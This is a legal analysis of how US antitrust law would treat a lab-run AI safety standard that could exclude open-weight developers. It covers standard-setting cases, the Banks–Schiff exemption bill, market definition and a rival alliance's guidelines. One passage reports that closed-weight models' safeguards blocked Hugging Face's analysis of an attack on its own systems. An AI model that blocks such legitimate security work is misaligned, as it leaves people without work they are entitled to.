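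American Needle sued under section 1. The league replied that it, the teams and the joint company were a single business when they licensed logos, and that a single business cannot conspire with itself. The Court unanimously disagreed. Each team had its own interests and could have competed with the others to license its logo, so their joint decision was an agreement regardless of the licensing company's legal form. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide under the rule of reason whether the agreement was unlawful.

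The labs are also separate companies that sell competing products, so a requirement they adopted by voting in SAFA would very likely count as an agreement, even if SAFA had its own staff and charter. Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, which would make it harder to attribute each decision to the labs. But if the labs had promised one another to obey the board's rules, that promise would itself be an agreement.

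Membership alone would not make a company liable for everything SAFA did. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers California held that even a seat on an association's board is not enough by itself. A plaintiff has to show what each defendant did to take part in the unlawful agreement.

A binding rule also does not necessarily exclude anyone. If the labs promised only to keep their own weights closed, Mistral could still publish its models and would compete with fewer free models from Google and OpenAI. People who had hoped to use those free models would have a stronger complaint than Mistral. The rule would hurt Mistral if large customers began buying only from SAFA members, or if the labs agreed to take action against outsiders.

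They could do so through the cloud providers, for example by jointly refusing to supply their own models to any provider that hosted an uncertified one. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had similarly refused to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal and rejected the harm from copying as an excuse. Courts have since become more reluctant to condemn boycotts without examining their effects, as in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. Still, a joint refusal of this kind would be the easiest arrangement for a developer to challenge. It would resemble the gas utilities' alleged refusal to supply gas for an unapproved heater in *Radiant Burners* (1961).

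One lab acting alone could make the same threat to a cloud provider. A court could examine the arrangement under section 1 only if the provider accepted the lab's condition, because otherwise there would be no agreement. Even then, the developer would probably find it harder to show that an agreement between one lab and one provider harmed competition in the whole market.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that proposals for a coordinated pause in AI development raise the same issues. One scheme would test models for dangerous capabilities and have several labs pause if one lab's model failed. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can order pauses, and highest if the labs sign a formal agreement with one another. Commitments, checks and penalties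 make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

SAFA's planners must similarly choose between a purely voluntary standard and one that the labs enforce. Developers, including those with the most dangerous models, could ignore a voluntary standard. An enforced standard might reduce the danger more but would be easier to challenge. Felstead's example of a shared auditor is also relevant because SAFA plans to certify auditors. Section 1 could still apply to labs that signed separate contracts with the same auditor if each signed because it knew that the others would.

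### Asking the government for a rule

The labs could also ask the government to impose the requirement. *Pennington* protects joint lobbying even when its aim is to eliminate competitors, and *Sessions Tank Liners v. Joor* (1994) shows how far that protection can reach. Joor made underground storage tanks, and Sessions repaired leaking ones by relining them. Joor persuaded an association of fire chiefs to change its model fire code so that owners had to remove leaking tanks. Local officials followed the code and refused permits for relining. A trial court ruled for Sessions, but the appeals court reversed because Sessions had lost its business through the officials' actions. If a state made SAFA's certificate a legal condition of releasing a model, a developer would similarly struggle to recover the resulting losses from the labs. Under *Allied Tube*, it might still recover losses caused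 by customers insisting on the certificate themselves. Antitrust law thus offers little help if large AI companies use fears about safety to obtain government protection from start-ups and open-source competitors, a risk that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, warned of in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

### What the proposed exemptions would leave

The labs' supporters want Congress or the antitrust agencies to reduce the legal risk of cooperating on safety. Their proposals differ greatly in how much of an excluded developer's claim they would preserve.

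Amodei's request is the vaguest. According to Huamani, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Taken literally, this would protect the labs' discussions but not a rule that came out of them, so a developer could still sue over the rule. A waiver would also need an act of Congress to stop private lawsuits, because a Justice Department promise not to prosecute does not bind private plaintiffs. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption.

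The most detailed proposal is the Banks–Schiff bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it in July. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senators also sought to put an antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

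The bill lists the security risks it covers, including help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. It would let companies share information and assistance to deal with those risks, and make agreements to reduce them by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use or development of AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before carrying out such an agreement.

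Those words could cover most of the sample standard. A closed-weight requirement limits release, compulsory evaluations delay it, and identity checks limit use. The text does not limit the exemption to agreements about the companies' own models. A court might add that limit, since courts interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, but an excluded developer could not count on it.

The bill rules out price-fixing, monopolisation and boycotts only in its part on sharing information and assistance. The part on delaying or limiting AI has no such clause, although Senator Banks's office (2026) describes the bill as preserving existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation. The missing clause is the bill's most serious gap for an excluded developer, and the sponsors could close it by applying the clause to both parts.

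The developer would have an important advantage because the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other aim. An internal message about how closed weights would weaken open-weight competitors could defeat the exemption. The developer would have to prove the underlying antitrust violation, as it does now.

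Once the labs proved their purpose, the developer would lose even if the rule was much stricter than necessary. The bill does not require the court to weigh the harm to competition or to look for a less restrictive alternative. The Justice Department could obtain an order against an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, but private plaintiffs could not. The bill would also keep the labs' notice to the department secret, so a developer might not know which danger the labs had cited.

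Developers that build on Chinese models would be especially exposed. The bill's covered risks include AI that a Chinese organisation develops or deploys in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. The labs could cite this provision to defend an agreement to keep a DeepSeek or Kimi model off the major clouds. An American start-up that had adapted the model for its own product would also lose access, although it had done nothing dangerous.

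Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. Its authors belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors on the text. The article argues that the burden of proof and the duty to notify the Justice Department make abuse highly unlikely, and that small developers could also use the exemption. As evidence that antitrust fears do harm, it cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Meserole said that the group's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's. This is a good argument for protecting the exchange of information, but a much weaker one for agreements that restrict other companies' models.

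*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes a narrower option, based on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, but it does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to restrictions with a demonstrable link to a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, but opposes a general exemption for AI labs. Under the proposal, an excluded developer could still sue, but it might recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

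The antitrust agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement. As of August they had issued no guidance on AI security. Those who urged them to cover the subject included Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre; the research organisation RAND; and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

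Guidance would weaken an excluded developer's claim the least. The agencies could use it to explain which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable, and a judge might find it persuasive, but the developer could still sue for triple damages. The bill's supporters see this as a flaw because the labs' lawyers would still worry about private suits. They point out that Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks in 2015, a year after the agencies issued guidance on such sharing.

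*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks instead. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out supporting an exemption because he believes the companies could use it to stifle competition.

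## Exclusion from the market and harm to competition

Under the rule of reason, a developer must prove not only that the labs agreed on a standard but also that the agreement harmed competition. A voluntary standard starts to exclude products when buyers, or the companies a developer relies on to reach them, refuse any that lack approval.

### How a voluntary standard can shut a product out

Suppose SAFA issues certificates and a bank wants a model to summarise loan files. The bank may ask for a certificate because running its own tests would cost more. If its insurer refuses to cover losses from uncertified models, the bank will probably choose a certified model even if its engineers prefer an uncertified one.

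The refusal can also come from companies between the developer and the bank. Cloud providers offer catalogues of models that customers can start using within minutes. If a provider drops an uncertified model, customers can still rent machines and install it themselves, but many lack the staff to do so. Repositories such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, could also delete uncertified models. A government agency could demand a certificate from its suppliers, who would then demand one from theirs.

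The labs are in a much weaker position if they caused private companies to refuse the product than if an insurer decided on its own or a government agency imposed the requirement.

### A gas burner and an oil-well rod

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples* (1961) concerned an Illinois company that made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested such burners and put a seal on those it approved. It twice declined to approve the company's burner, which the company claimed was safer and more efficient than approved ones. The company sued the association and ten of its members: two gas utilities, two pipeline companies and six burner manufacturers.

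The Seventh Circuit's earlier decision in *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1959) describes the alleged scheme in more detail. Manufacturers and utilities had seats on the committee that approved burners, and some of those manufacturers competed with Radiant Burners. The utilities, each the only gas supplier in its area, allegedly refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. Radiant Burners also accused the association and the utilities of cutting off dealers who stocked unapproved burners, spreading false reports about the burners' safety and persuading towns to require the seal by law.

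The Seventh Circuit dismissed the case. It found no boycott, because none of the defendants normally bought from the company or sold to it, and the association had tested the burner and merely declined to approve it. It also found no harm to the public, because the company had not shown that fewer burners were being sold overall or that people had lost a better product.

The Supreme Court reversed. Nobody will buy a burner, however good, without gas to run it. The Court held that the alleged refusal to supply gas was a restraint that the Sherman Act forbids without proof of wider harm, even when the victim is too small to matter to the economy. But the Court had only the complaint before it, so it assumed the allegations were true and sent the case back. It also relied on the refusal of gas, not on the missing seal.

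In the Fifth Circuit case *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), Consolidated's whole complaint was that its product lacked the seal of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the only US body that set standards for oilfield equipment. Consolidated made sucker rods, which form a long string inside an oil well and drive the pump at the bottom. Other manufacturers forged each rod from a single piece of steel, but Consolidated screwed the ends on, which was cheaper. In 1981, its first year of sales, it sold nearly 12 million feet of rods without API approval.

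Consolidated applied for API's mark of approval in June 1981. A committee of companies that used the rods found that the rods' tensile strength did not meet the existing specification. API began to revise the specification after Consolidated threatened to sue, and it granted the mark in April 1983. Consolidated sued a week later over the lost time. Meanwhile the oil boom had collapsed, and the company went into receivership.

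The Fifth Circuit ruled for API without a trial, even though API might have had no good reason for the delay. Oil companies had always been free to buy unmarked rods, and many had. The court compared API's mark to a favourable review in a consumer magazine, which helps sales because readers trust it. If API judged products badly, customers who tried unmarked rods would eventually stop trusting the mark. In the meantime, a manufacturer could offer warranties, free samples or independent tests. The court also worried that judges would otherwise have to review every decision of every standards committee.

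The law professor Lawrence Sullivan had argued that even a purely advisory standard should be illegal outright if it was unreasonable. The Fifth Circuit rejected that stricter rule but accepted that an advisory standard could still be illegal under the rule of reason.

A developer could distinguish its case from Consolidated's in two ways. First, the labs behind SAFA compete with the developers it might certify, whereas the users on API's committee had no reason to drive out a cheap supplier. Second, customers would find it harder to discover that a safety certificate was worthless. An oil company notices when a rod breaks, but a bank that tries an uncertified model can see how well it summarises loan files, not whether it would help someone design a virus.

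### When courts condemn a boycott outright

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* explains why the gas burner and the oil-well rod led to different results. About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest ran a purchasing cooperative, which expelled Pacific Stationery in 1978 without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices as members but lost its yearly rebate. In its last year as a member, Pacific had sales of about $7.6 million and received a rebate of about $10,000.

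An appeals court had ruled the expulsion illegal outright because Pacific had no chance to contest it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because an expulsion's legality under antitrust law does not depend on fair procedures. SAFA could therefore give developers a full right of appeal and still violate the Sherman Act.

The Court said that the boycotts it had condemned outright generally cut a competitor off from something it needed, directly or by pressuring its suppliers or customers. The firms involved often dominated their market, and they generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott does not need all these features to be illegal outright. But buying cooperatives usually reduce costs, so the Court wanted evidence that a cooperative had market power or unique access to something essential.

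Market power matters because a competitor can often get around a refusal by firms that lack it. If the labs told cloud providers to choose between the labs' models and uncertified ones, a provider that could easily replace the labs' models might ignore the demand, but one that would lose most of its AI customers without those models could not. The labs would have the best chance of avoiding the per se rule if they showed a plausible safety benefit.

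Pacific also argued that the cooperative had really expelled it for running a competing wholesale business. The Court said such a motive might be more troubling, but that courts should consider it under the rule of reason.

### What an excluded developer must prove

Under the rule of reason, the developer usually begins by defining the relevant market, which consists of the products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes and the area in which they can buy them. Consolidated failed badly at this step. The Fifth Circuit did not know how many sucker rods companies bought each year, how many firms made them, how many carried API's mark, or whether buyers had alternatives. A developer suing over SAFA would need the same kind of figures for AI models.

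The developer must also show foreclosure, the loss of customers, suppliers or sales channels that it needs to compete. Suppose the cloud providers that require a certificate handle 60 percent of all sales, but half of the affected customers would follow the developer to another host. The standard then closes off about 30 percent of the market. In cases about exclusive contracts, courts have seldom objected to foreclosure below 30 or 40 percent. Those figures are only a rough guide here, because those contracts were between a supplier and a buyer, whereas competitors set this standard together.

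Foreclosure must also harm competition, through higher prices or worse products. If ten other developers offer similar models at similar prices, customers may lose very little when one developer leaves the market.

To show antitrust injury, the developer must link its own loss to that harm. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a large company bought several failing bowling centres and kept them open. Competing centres sued for the profits they would have made if those centres had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the competitors' losses came from continued competition. An AI developer would have a similar problem if SAFA's tests accurately showed that its model was dangerous and customers chose a safer one. The developer would have an antitrust injury if cloud providers dropped the model under pressure from the labs and prices then rose.

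Finally, the developer must prove causation. Addamax failed to do so in the First Circuit's *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (1998), even though the court assumed that its opponents had broken the law. Addamax sold security software for Unix, an operating system for larger computers. In 1988 Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and other computer makers founded the Open Software Foundation to develop a version of Unix that would compete with AT&T's. The foundation invited bids for a security component in 1989 and chose Addamax's competitor SecureWare.

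Addamax began to phase out its software and sued in 1991. It alleged that the foundation and its backers had conspired to force down the price of security software and weaken Addamax as a supplier. The two sides agreed to hold a trial on causation and damages first, with the judge assuming that the alleged conduct had happened and was illegal.

After hearing evidence for 12 days, the judge found that this conduct was not a material cause of Addamax's losses. The product was late, expensive and more elaborate than customers needed, and it had never received an important government certification. AT&T was a strong competitor, and Addamax had begun losing customers before the foundation chose SecureWare. Addamax argued that winning the contract would have been an endorsement that brought in other sales. The First Circuit treated that as a question of fact and upheld the judge's findings.

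An AI developer might similarly argue that a SAFA certificate would have won it more customers. It would need evidence, such as emails from customers who cancelled because it lacked the certificate. A company can recover damages if the violation was a material cause of its losses, even if bad management also contributed.

Damages depend on how much the developer would have earned without the refusal. Suppose a developer's yearly revenue falls from $50 million to $40 million, cloud providers then refuse to keep hosting its model, and revenue falls to $25 million the next year. If revenue would have fallen by another $10 million anyway, the refusal caused only $5 million of that year's $15 million drop. A court would then subtract the costs the developer saved by selling less and triple the remaining loss.

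### Do open-weight and closed-weight models compete?

Economists often define a market by imagining that one company sells all the products in a group. If the company could profitably raise the price by a small amount, usually 5 percent, the group is a market. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to other products, the market has to include those products.

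Suppose one company sold every leading closed-weight model at $1 a unit, and each unit cost it $0.40 to supply. A 5 percent increase would raise its profit from $0.60 to $0.65 a unit. The largest share of sales it could lose without becoming worse off is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) = 7.7 percent

If more customers than that would move to open-weight models, the two kinds belong in the same market.

A narrow market definition can both help and hurt an open-weight developer's case. Suppose customers use 100 units of closed-weight models, 75 of them sold by the labs, and 100 units of open-weight models. The labs have 75 percent of a closed-weight market but only 37.5 percent of a combined market. The narrow market makes the labs look dominant, but an open-weight developer does not compete in it and would struggle to explain how its exclusion reduced competition there.

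The developer would probably do better to argue for the combined market and focus on what happens after the exclusion. If the standard removed the open-weight models and their users moved to closed-weight ones in the same proportions, the labs' share would double to 75 percent.

Figures from 2025 support both sides. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Closed-weight models handled about 80 percent of the usage although they cost about six times as much on average. Open-weight models typically caught up with the leading closed ones within months. The labs could argue that customers who pay six times as much do not regard the cheaper models as substitutes. The developer could reply that what matters is how many customers would switch if closed-weight prices rose further.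 OpenRouter's figures also leave out models that companies run on their own machines.

Some customers choose open-weight models for reasons other than price. In July 2026 Hugging Face tried to use leading closed-weight models to analyse an attack on its systems, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although this shows that an open-weight model can replace a closed one for serious work, the closed-weight models were no substitute for GLM on that task. That suggests a court might find a separate market for models that customers can run and adapt themselves. A standard could badly harm competition in that market without most chatbot users noticing.

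The test is hard to apply to free models because a 5 percent increase in a price of zero is still zero. A court could instead apply the increase to the full cost of running a model, including computing and staff, or ask how customers would respond to a small loss of quality. It would also have to be careful if the labs already charged far more than a competitive price, because customers may then switch to poor substitutes they would have ignored at a lower price.

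### Who else could sue

Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose "business or property" is harmed by an antitrust violation can claim triple damages, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Radiant Burners*. Anyone threatened with loss from a violation can ask for an injunction. Later decisions have narrowed who can claim damages.

Customers who buy directly from the labs could sue if the standard raised the price they paid. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), a company that buys an application built on a lab's model usually cannot claim federal damages for a price increase passed on to it, although some state laws allow such claims. A business that had to replace a free model with a paid one could show a financial loss, but a hobbyist who lost only privacy or convenience probably could not.

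Companies that sell hosting for open-weight models could argue that the labs had taken away part of their business. Nvidia might sell fewer chips to those hosts, but a court would probably consider its loss too indirect. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. The Justice Department does not have to show an antitrust injury of its own, which makes it the most useful plaintiff if many users each suffer a small harm.

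### If nobody relies on the certificate

Suppose the labs adopt all four requirements of the sample standard, but customers, insurers and cloud providers ignore them. An outside developer can still publish its weights despite (a), skip the evaluations in (b), disregard the compute threshold in (c) and serve customers without the identity checks in (d). The developer is in much the same position as Consolidated during the oil boom, and a court would probably dismiss its claim. The labs may even lose customers to outsiders, because only the labs bear the costs of the standard.

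A developer could ask for an injunction before it lost any sales, but it would need evidence that a loss was likely. An announcement that a large cloud provider would require the certificate from next January might be enough, though a general fear that a provider might someday require it would not be.

### If the large clouds require it

Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google refuse to host any model without a certificate. If each provider decides this independently because customers ask for certified models, the case still resembles Consolidated's. If the labs made the providers refuse, or the providers agreed with the labs to do so, the case becomes much more like *Radiant Burners*.

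These three providers are less neutral than the oil companies on API's committee. Google is one of the labs, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each could gain if a competing developer lost customers. But they also earn money from hosting open-weight models, and refusing to host uncertified ones would cost them some of that revenue. Red Hat, which makes open-source software, says it signed a letter from Microsoft about open weights and American leadership in AI. There is no sign so far that the large cloud providers plan to refuse uncertified models.

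A model needs computing power much as a burner needs gas. But the gas utilities had local monopolies, whereas a developer that lost access to the three largest clouds could turn to smaller hosts, and its customers could run an open-weight model on their own machines. The labs would argue that the developer had lost a convenient sales channel but could still reach the market. The developer would have to show that the alternatives were too small, slow or expensive for most customers.

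The four requirements would also exclude different developers. Under (a), a developer with a highly capable model could not get a certificate without giving up open weights, however much money it had. Under (b), a developer could pay for the evaluations and return to the clouds, unless the cost or delay was too great. Developers below the threshold in (c) would escape the duties, unless the clouds demanded a certificate from them anyway. Under (d), a cloud provider could check the identity of customers who used its hosted copy but not of people who downloaded the weights, so the developer might have to choose between hosting and free downloads.

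### If a rival body offers another certificate

A second certificate could give excluded developers another way to reassure customers. The Open Secure AI Alliance is the organisation most likely to offer one. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for AI security, and its founding partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face, IBM and Salesforce. Within about a week it had more than 120 members, including large buyers of technology such as BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

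Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, on 2 September. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* lists Microsoft and Mistral among the members. The move makes the alliance less dependent on Nvidia, which could matter to buyers because Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models. Companies from both camps also back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* names Nvidia as a backer alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

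The alliance published its first draft guidelines on 4 August under the name Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which has no connection with SAFA. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares them to NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would warn the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. The same process would apply to open and closed systems, and no single company or part of the industry would control the findings.

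Cybersecurity Dive reports that participants would have to share information within set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. They would also have to keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

SAFE, however, covers what companies do after something goes wrong, while the sample standard governs which models they may release and to whom. SAFE is not a certificate, so a bank that wanted proof of a model's safety before buying it could not rely on SAFE. The draft does allow for reusable tests and reference configurations, and the alliance or someone else could later build a certificate on them.

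If the alliance issued a certificate that accepted open weights, and the clouds recognised it alongside SAFA's, an open-weight developer could stay in their catalogues without meeting requirement (a), and its antitrust claim against the labs would largely disappear. If the clouds recognised only SAFA's, the alliance's certificate would help the developer with customers who use other hosts or their own machines, but the developer would remain shut out of the main channel, the clouds' catalogues. The labs would still cite the alliance's certificate as proof that developers had a choice, so the developer would need figures on how many customers accepted it.

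Competition between certificates could also weaken safety if developers chose the certifier with the weakest requirements. The labs might respond by pressing cloud providers to reject the alliance's certificate. That would give the developer stronger evidence of exclusion than the original standard did, although the labs could defend themselves by showing that the alliance's certificate missed serious dangers.

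## Sound technical basis: how courts test a standard that shuts out a product

If a developer proves that the labs agreed on a standard and that the standard harmed competition by excluding its model, the labs will probably answer that the model is dangerous. A court can test that answer by looking for a sound technical basis, meaning evidence and expert reasoning that link the requirement to the hazard. It can also look for signs that the stated safety reason is a pretext. In a speech on self-regulation, a US Department of Justice official warned that in the worst cases an industry's rules can serve as a "smokescreen" for competitors who simply want to restrain trade.

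Courts mostly examine who decided to exclude a product, what those people knew and what they did with the result. They rarely decide for themselves whether the product was dangerous.

### Steel and plastic conduit

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel, and Allied Tube was the largest U.S. producer. That year Indian Head began to offer plastic conduit made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC). It claimed that PVC conduit bent more easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But scientists had reason to worry that it might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

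Indian Head needed the approval of the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, unions, insurers and firefighters. The association publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes. Private testing laboratories normally refused to list a product that did not meet the code, and many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it.

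One of the association's expert panels approved the plastic conduit in December 1979. The proposal then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

Allied and other steel companies agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

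The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to change the result because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head sued. Allied admitted that it had conspired to keep the plastic conduit out of the code and that it had a financial interest in doing so. The jury, applying the rule of reason, found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. It still held Allied liable because Allied had subverted the association's process, harmed competition, and could have expressed its opposition in a less restrictive way. The jury awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law would triple to $11.4 million. The award covered losses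 from the code's direct effect on the market, but not from its adoption into law.

Allied's sincere belief that the fumes were toxic does not explain why it recruited 155 voters who did not understand the fire tests. It could have raised its concern by presenting the tests to the members.

The exclusion was also broader than the concern about high-rise fires, because the 1981 code did not approve plastic conduit for small buildings either. The association approved it for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. The later approvals do not prove that caution was wrong in 1980, but the 1984 code shows how the rule might have matched the hazard more closely.

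### What the Supreme Court decided

*Allied Tube* did not establish when a safety standard violates antitrust law. The trial judge had set aside the verdict, reasoning that the association resembled a legislature and the steel companies therefore had the same protection as the lobbyists in *Pennington*. An appeals court disagreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two. The Court had also agreed to consider whether Allied's conduct violated the Sherman Act, but it dropped that question and said it was not setting out rules of liability for private standards.

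The Court held only that a company has no immunity for a standard's direct effects on the market, at least when the company has an economic interest and "exercises decisionmaking authority" in writing the standard for a private association of market participants. The steel companies could still lobby state and local governments together, and they could argue against the plastic conduit before a neutral standards body as long as their scientific evidence was accurate.

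The labs in the sample standard hold most of the votes, so they would almost certainly have no immunity for the standard's own effect on the market. Even Allied's lawyer conceded that the steel companies would have had no immunity if the association's rules had let them veto changes to the code. A majority of votes gives the labs at least as much power as a veto.

The Court said that safety standards should rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments". A separate condition is that procedures must keep interested members from biasing the result. If steel companies controlled the vote, the standard would fail the procedural condition even if they were right about the fumes. A fair vote would not satisfy the condition on expert judgment if the voters had never seen the evidence.

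The Court did not define the phrase. "Merits" suggests that the decision should depend on the strength of the reasons rather than the number of supporters. "Objective" suggests that an expert with nothing to gain could find the reasoning sound. Neither word requires every expert to come from outside the industry.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the people who understand a product best are mostly those who design, make and sell it, and that excluding them would make standards less useful. The majority replied that many standards bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition. White's objection has some force for AI, since many people who know how to test the most capable models work for the labs that built them. But the Court distinguished persuading a decision-maker from being one. SAFA could apply that distinction by letting the labs' researchers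 present evidence and leaving the vote to people who work for neither the labs nor their competitors.

### A letter about a boiler part

The steel companies needed hundreds of votes to exclude a competitor's product, but in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), a few people discredited one with a letter.

A heating boiler can overheat or explode if its water runs low, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a version that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

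The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which had more than 90,000 members, wrote the boiler safety code that forty-six states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code's section on heating boilers. After Hydrolevel won the contract, James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. They decided to write to the society asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code.

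The society forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer himself. The society sent it out as an "unofficial response" on its own stationery, signed by a full-time employee. The response in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device. Hydrolevel later asked for a correction, but customers remained reluctant to buy even after the society's committee replied.

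The relevant rule required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge glass. It did not mention time delays. A delay could be dangerous if the water kept falling, but a manufacturer might solve this by setting the device to react at a higher water level. A fair answer would have discussed that possibility.

Hydrolevel sued after James's part in drafting the letter became public. The other defendants settled, and the case against the society went to trial. According to Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court, the jury found that the society had taken part in a conspiracy and set damages at $3.3 million, which led to a judgment of $7.5 million.

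The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that it should not have to pay for what volunteers had done without its approval and for someone else's benefit. James and Hardin had appeared to act for the society, and their statements carried weight because of its reputation. If the society were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid learning what its committees were doing. The Court did not need to decide whether time delays were safe.

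SAFA could face the same problem even if its board were independent. Suppose its rules require "adequate protection against misuse", and an employee of one lab sits on the committee that interprets the phrase. The lab asks the committee whether a model that users can retrain offers adequate protection, and its employee helps write the reply that it does not. The lab's sales staff then forward the reply to a bank about to sign a contract with Mistral. SAFA could then be liable along with the lab. It could reduce the risk by keeping members away from questions that affect their competitors and by publishing every interpretation with its reasons. A numerical test would also leave less room for a slanted answer than a word like "adequate".

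### Couplings for sewer pipes

An excluded company does not win its case just because its competitors helped write the standard. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained why in *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988).

Clamp-All made couplings that join pipes. Its couplings resisted higher water pressure than those of its main competitors and were easier to install, but their list price was four to five times as high. The competitors belonged to a trade association, the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute, which published a detailed specification for its members' type of coupling. The institute then persuaded private standards bodies and plumbing authorities to refer to the specification in their own rules.

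Breyer saw nothing unreasonable in that. The specification gave buyers an inexpensive way to check that a coupling was of the institute's type and met local rules. Writing one specification also cost less than having every manufacturer write its own. Just as General Motors has no duty to certify a Toyota, the institute had no duty to write a specification for Clamp-All's different product. If Clamp-All lost sales because buyers were better informed, that was a harm competition is supposed to cause.

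This reasoning applies only to what Breyer called legitimate standard-setting. A plaintiff could still win by showing that a standard served no legitimate purpose or was unnecessarily harmful. The plaintiff could also have a case if a company forced a standards body to adopt the company's own specification, or prevented competitors from seeking approval.

Clamp-All accused the institute of something close to that. In 1979, at Clamp-All's request, the American Society of Sanitary Engineers formed a subcommittee to write a standard for couplings. Clamp-All proposed four grades based on resistance to water pressure. With only one representative of the institute present, the subcommittee recommended three grades, which would also have helped Clamp-All sell its stronger coupling. The institute then proposed a single grade that both sides' products could meet and urged its members to come to the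 next meeting. Six of the 16 people who attended were from the institute, and the subcommittee switched to the single grade. The society later decided not to adopt a standard.

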